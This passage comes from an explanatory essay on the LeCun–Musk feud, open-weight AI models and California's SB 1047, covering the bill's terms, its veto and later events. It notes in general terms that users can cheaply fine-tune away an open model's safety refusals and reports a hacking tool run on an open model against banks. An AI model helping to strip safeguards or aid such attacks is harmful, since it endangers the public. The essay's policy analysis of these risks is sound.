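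LeCun clarified that he meant publishing "in some way". He said that science advances when people verify, reproduce and improve on one another's ideas, and that unpublished research will probably have no impact. But his first claim was about whether research is science, which is a separate question from whether it has any impact.

Secret industrial research is a problem for both claims. Suppose chemists at a battery company run careful experiments, repeat one another's measurements and discover a material that doubles a battery's life. The company keeps the recipe secret and sells millions of batteries. The discovery has had a large impact, and since people other than the discoverer have tested it, it would be odd to say that the chemists had not done science. Marcus objected similarly that LeCun had confused discovery with publication, its "common currency". He noted that companies do plenty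 of science in private and that a lot of published work is poor science.

The secrecy does prevent outsiders from finding the chemists' mistakes or building on their success. Competitors have to repeat the discovery, and if the company fails, the knowledge may disappear with it. 4gravitons, a physicist's blog, defended LeCun on these grounds. Alchemists learned some useful things, but they wrote in code, so their knowledge never built up as chemistry later did. The blog even accepted that the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, was not fully science, since the Soviet Union had to rediscover most of it, apart from what its spies stole. But it conceded that the project's scientists published to one another in internal reports, and that a closed community can probably do science, only more slowly.

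Andrew Oh-Willeke, a reader of the blog, objected that publication cannot be what makes work science. Scientists often hold back results for months or years, he argued, and nobody thinks their work becomes science on the day of release. The blogger answered that "science" describes the habits of a whole community, so one person's delay matters little, but a community that always kept its results secret would lack something essential.

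That reply makes a weaker version of LeCun's claim defensible. Science as a shared enterprise depends on people making their work public, but a single piece of research can be good science even if nobody else sees it. LeCun's original sentence was about a single piece of research, so it was too strong. His prediction about being forgotten was even weaker. Marcus, who scored the quarrel as a 1–1 draw, thought nobody would soon forget Musk's electric cars and reusable rockets.

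LeCun seems to have meant what he said about openness. In 2026 he said he had left Meta partly because of talk there of restricting publications, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

### How much of this was about existential risk?

Very little of the quarrel was about AI doom. LeCun mocked Musk for warning that AI would kill everyone while hiring people to build it, and a week later he listed the warning among Musk's false predictions. Musk did not defend the warning in any of the widely reported exchanges.

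The charge of inconsistency had some merit. Musk launched xAI less than six months after signing the call for a pause (Fortune, 2023), and a job applicant could reasonably wonder whether he believed his own warnings. But acting against a warning doesn't make it false, just as a heavy smoker can be right that smoking kills. Musk might have been insincere, or he might have thought that other companies would build powerful AI anyway and that he would do it more safely. Neither explanation is evidence of how dangerous AI is. His conduct would matter more if his word were the main reason to believe the warning, but Hinton and Bengio had given arguments that didn't depend on him.

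LeCun also made the warning sound more certain than it was. Musk had put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 20%, and at the British government's AI summit in November 2023 he said only that there was "some chance, above zero". His forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 had a number and a date, and it failed. But the lack of a catastrophe so far does not disprove a 10% to 20% risk of one in the future. To show that Musk's estimate was too high, LeCun would have needed the arguments he made elsewhere about how people would design AI.

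Kahn (2024), in *Elon Musk's $6 billion xAI fundraise shows he's serious*, called the spat silly and thought it missed the important point. He argued that large financial interests were behind every leading AI project, including Meta's and Musk's, and he doubted that the public could trust any of them without a regulator.

### Later rounds

In August 2025 the two men disagreed again, after Musk dropped the job title "researcher" at xAI and said everyone there was an engineer. LeCun objected that research and engineering are different activities, and that a company which judges them by the same standards may lose its chance of a breakthrough. It was much the same argument as in 2024, applied to how a company organizes its staff.

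SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. By May all 11 of Musk's xAI co-founders had left, including Babuschkin, Fortune (2026) reported. LeCun told CNBC the following month that xAI was "kind of a failure, frankly", and that Musk would struggle to hire leading researchers because of how he had treated the previous team. Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure,’ Reignites Feud* presented the departures as proof that LeCun was right about Musk as a boss. They are some evidence for that, although few of the founders have said why they left. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own company.

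Musk has changed his emphasis on regulation since he told LeCun to prepare for it. He supported SB 1047 in August 2024. According to Fortune, he more recently told *The Economist* that the leading AI companies should review one another's models before release, and that the government should step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem the others had found.

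## Why did LeCun defend open models and fight SB 1047?

LeCun told Fridman that control of AI by a few companies was a much bigger danger than any other. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so the owners of the assistants could influence what everyone read. He argued that a democracy would need many assistants, made by people with different languages and values, just as it needs many newspapers. Few organizations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but if one of them publishes its model's weights, thousands of others can adapt the model.

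He also argued in a post that without open-source AI there would be "no AI start-up ecosystem and no academic research on large models" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). A startup can fine-tune an open-weight model for its own product, and a scientist can study its internal workings. With a closed model, both can usually only send questions and read the answers.

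### The case against releasing weights

Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but he did not think it was always good. *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the model was already out and "we can never go back". Hinton made a similar point when he joked about open-sourcing nuclear weapons.

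A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer ban a user or switch the model off, as the developer of a closed model can. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which takes very little work compared with the original training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times less text than GPT-4's training used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars.

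The permanence that worried Bengio is also part of what makes open weights useful. A startup that relies on a downloaded copy doesn't risk losing it, as it would if the owner of a closed model withdrew access. Bengio wanted a democratic process, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident", to weigh the risks and benefits. This partly answered LeCun's worry about concentrated power, because a company that publishes a powerful model makes an irreversible decision for everyone else.

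The journalist Timothy Lee defended open models by comparing them to trucks in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Anyone can turn a truck into a bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel, and no manufacturer could promise to prevent it, but it would be crazy to ban trucks. Similarly, an AI model that helps criminals attack computers may help defenders even more. The comparison is reasonable for harms that a society can absorb, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Lee accepted that truly existential risks would justify strict limits. LeCun's defense of open weights therefore depended on his belief that such dangerous systems were still far off.

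### What SB 1047 would have required

In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a *covered model* was one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Its developer would have had to:

1. protect the model against theft before training began, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly;
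2. test before release whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep it back if the risk was unreasonable;
3. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Under SB 1047, critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI system that committed serious crimes with little human oversight. Harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. These harms fall far short of human extinction, so a person could support the bill without believing in AI doom.

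Wiener softened the bill several times. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability before training the model. Later drafts required "reasonable assurance" instead, and the final one required "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Wiener had added the $100 million minimum by June. In August he dropped a proposed regulatory agency, the Frontier Model Division, along with the penalty of perjury for false statements.

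Supporters of open models particularly disliked the shutdown duty because they feared developers would have to build a kill switch into models that other people had downloaded. Amendments in June limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was still warning that the "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, but the amendments had already made this a poor objection.

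The rules on modified copies were a more serious problem. The original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone else had done a great deal of further training, which the June draft set at 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, admitted that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much modification. The final text added an awkwardly worded cost threshold of $10 million. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than that, far more than anyone needs to spend to remove safeguards. But developers still had to describe how they tested for the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

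### What would have changed for Llama?

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and reported that training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is 38% of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have applied to it.

If Meta had then trained a successor with three times as much computing, it would have used 1.14 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. Lee estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so the training would have cost about $114 million, and the successor would have been a covered model. If computing prices had halved before training began, the cost would have been $57 million and the bill would not have applied, however capable the model was.

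For the $114 million model, Meta would have had to consider what people could do with it after removing its safeguards. If tests showed that even a copy without safeguards gave no material help with a critical harm, Meta could have published the weights. If they showed an unreasonable risk, Meta would have had to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that users could not remove. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $11.4 million, or 10% of the computing cost. Meta could easily afford this, but a court could also have awarded damages for the harm, plus punitive damages.

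Lee thought Meta's lawyers would probably tell the company not to release models above the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that if the bill stopped a company, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Both thought the bill might deter large open releases, but they disagreed about whether this would be a loss.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued in June that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models, and that a version that covered them would block all large-scale open-source development. Lee also thought the bill might be ineffective, since companies were learning to build better models with less computing. If so, it would have done little to improve safety or harm startups.

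### LeCun's campaign on X

In June LeCun asked on X whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He then warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", which he called "pretty apocalyptic".

Few startups could have spent $100 million on training one model, so hardly any would have had to comply with the bill themselves. LeCun's warning makes sense only as a prediction about their suppliers. For it to come true, Meta would have had to stop releasing its largest models, no other developer could have replaced them, and startups would have had to find both smaller open models and paid access to closed ones inadequate. The first condition was plausible, as Lee showed. The second was already doubtful in June 2024, when *What policy makers need to know about AI* judged two Chinese open models generally stronger than Llama 3. Even if all three conditions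 had been met, the result would have been fewer and weaker startups, which is bad but far from the end of the industry. The bill also applied to any company doing business in California, so startups could not have escaped it by moving to Texas.

On 12 July LeCun praised an "excellent argument" by Andrew Ng and called the bill "ignominious". He said in a post that it would "essentially kill open source AI and significantly slow down or stop AI innovation" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). The argument was very likely Ng's letter *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, where he objected that the bill's requirements were unclear and that it regulated AI technology instead of its applications.

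Ng's distinction works well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but less well for a criminal or a foreign spy with an open-weight model, who will ignore rules about applications. The developer may be the last person in the chain whom the law can influence. Ng's argument that the bill was unclear was stronger, because nobody knew how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk", or whether it would let Meta weigh a model's benefits to defenders against its harms.

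Hinton and Bengio answered LeCun's side in a letter with Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They argued that severe risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades" and were likely enough to justify safety tests. Bengio added in his Fortune article that the requirements were close to what the leading companies had already promised voluntarily, and that the public should not let corporations "grade their own homework". If he was right about the promises, the bill should have required little more of a company that was keeping them.

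Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directly contradicted LeCun's forecast by predicting that if the bill passed, the "stifling of AI progress that critics doomsay about will fail to materialize".

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies sent Governor Newsom a letter urging him to sign the bill. They warned that powerful models might give more people access to biological weapons. Hinton endorsed the letter. The next day, VentureBeat reported, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed "their inexperience", their naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

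LeCun was almost certainly describing the AI company employees who supported the bill, and some of them may well have been young and overexcited about their own projects. But Hinton and Bengio, who were as experienced as LeCun and did not work for an AI company, had looked at the same question and also supported the bill, so inexperience is a weak explanation for the view. The employees had also seen unreleased models that LeCun had not.

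### Who stood to gain?

LeCun had long suspected that large companies wanted regulation to shut out open competitors. Fortune (2024) noted that many people had been suspicious when Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023. The fight over SB 1047 did not fit this theory well, because two of the closed companies, OpenAI and Google, opposed the bill, as did Meta. Anthropic first asked for large changes, and after the amendments said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

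Meta had an obvious interest in defeating the bill, because it was the American company most likely to publish a covered model's weights. Openness was also a business strategy. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that Meta had saved billions of dollars by sharing its data-center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them. LeCun's sympathy for startups was probably sincere, since he had defended open research for years, but his argument also served his employer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned hardest against the bill in the name of "little tech", had invested in OpenAI and in Fei-Fei Li's new company. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, sat on Meta's board.

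The bill's supporters had interests of a different kind. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to place Bengio's article. The bill's main sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, thought an existential threat from AI was very likely. Critics reasonably asked whether a bill with such backers was as modest as it looked. The employees who signed the September letter had less to gain, since several of their companies opposed the bill. Kokotajlo had given up his OpenAI shares so he could speak freely.

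Musk again disagreed with LeCun, posting on 26 August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He had just opened a huge computing cluster in Memphis for xAI, so the bill would probably have applied to his own models. It would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing, so it is hard to tell whether he was acting against his own interests or trying to hurt a competitor.

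### The veto

The State Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as LeCun had wanted, but largely for reasons other than LeCun's. The veto message (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open models. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A law that also covered those smaller models would have applied to more open models than SB 1047 did. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, which was close to Ng's point about applications. But he rejected the idea that there was "no problem here to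 solve", and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Ng celebrated in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and said open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realized. It is hard to tell how much the campaign on X contributed. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter of the bill thought Andreessen Horowitz had attracted most of the attention on X but might not have had the most political influence.

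### What happened to open models afterwards

Because of the veto, nobody found out whether SB 1047 would have killed open-source AI. Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on new rules, and on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much milder bill also by Wiener. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill set no standards for these documents and required developers only to explain whether and how they dealt with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not forbid companies to release models that pose an unreasonable risk. Those were the parts of SB 1047 most likely to deter Meta, so the survival of open models under SB 53 is little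 evidence for or against LeCun's forecast.

Meta has since become less open with its strongest models, even though SB 1047 never took effect. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that runs on a personal computer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay the same day warning against control of AI by a select few, much as LeCun used to. But when Meta released the more powerful Muse Spark 1.3 three weeks later, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Companies evidently have other reasons to keep weights private, which makes it harder to say what further effect the bill would have had.

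American businesses have turned to Chinese open models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation that focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairs found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model could compete on price and performance. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that it could need six months to replace one Chinese model.

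LeCun was right that many companies would come to depend on open weights. The investigation also supports Bengio, because the chairs cited public reports that an attacker had used an open-source hacking tool, running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to break into several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn.

Competitive American open models became scarce even though SB 1047 never became law. Startups survived because Chinese developers supplied open models instead, which counts against LeCun's assumption that startups needed Meta. But this doesn't settle what would have happened under SB 1047, because Chinese developers might also have held back their largest models if a release could have led to lawsuits in California.
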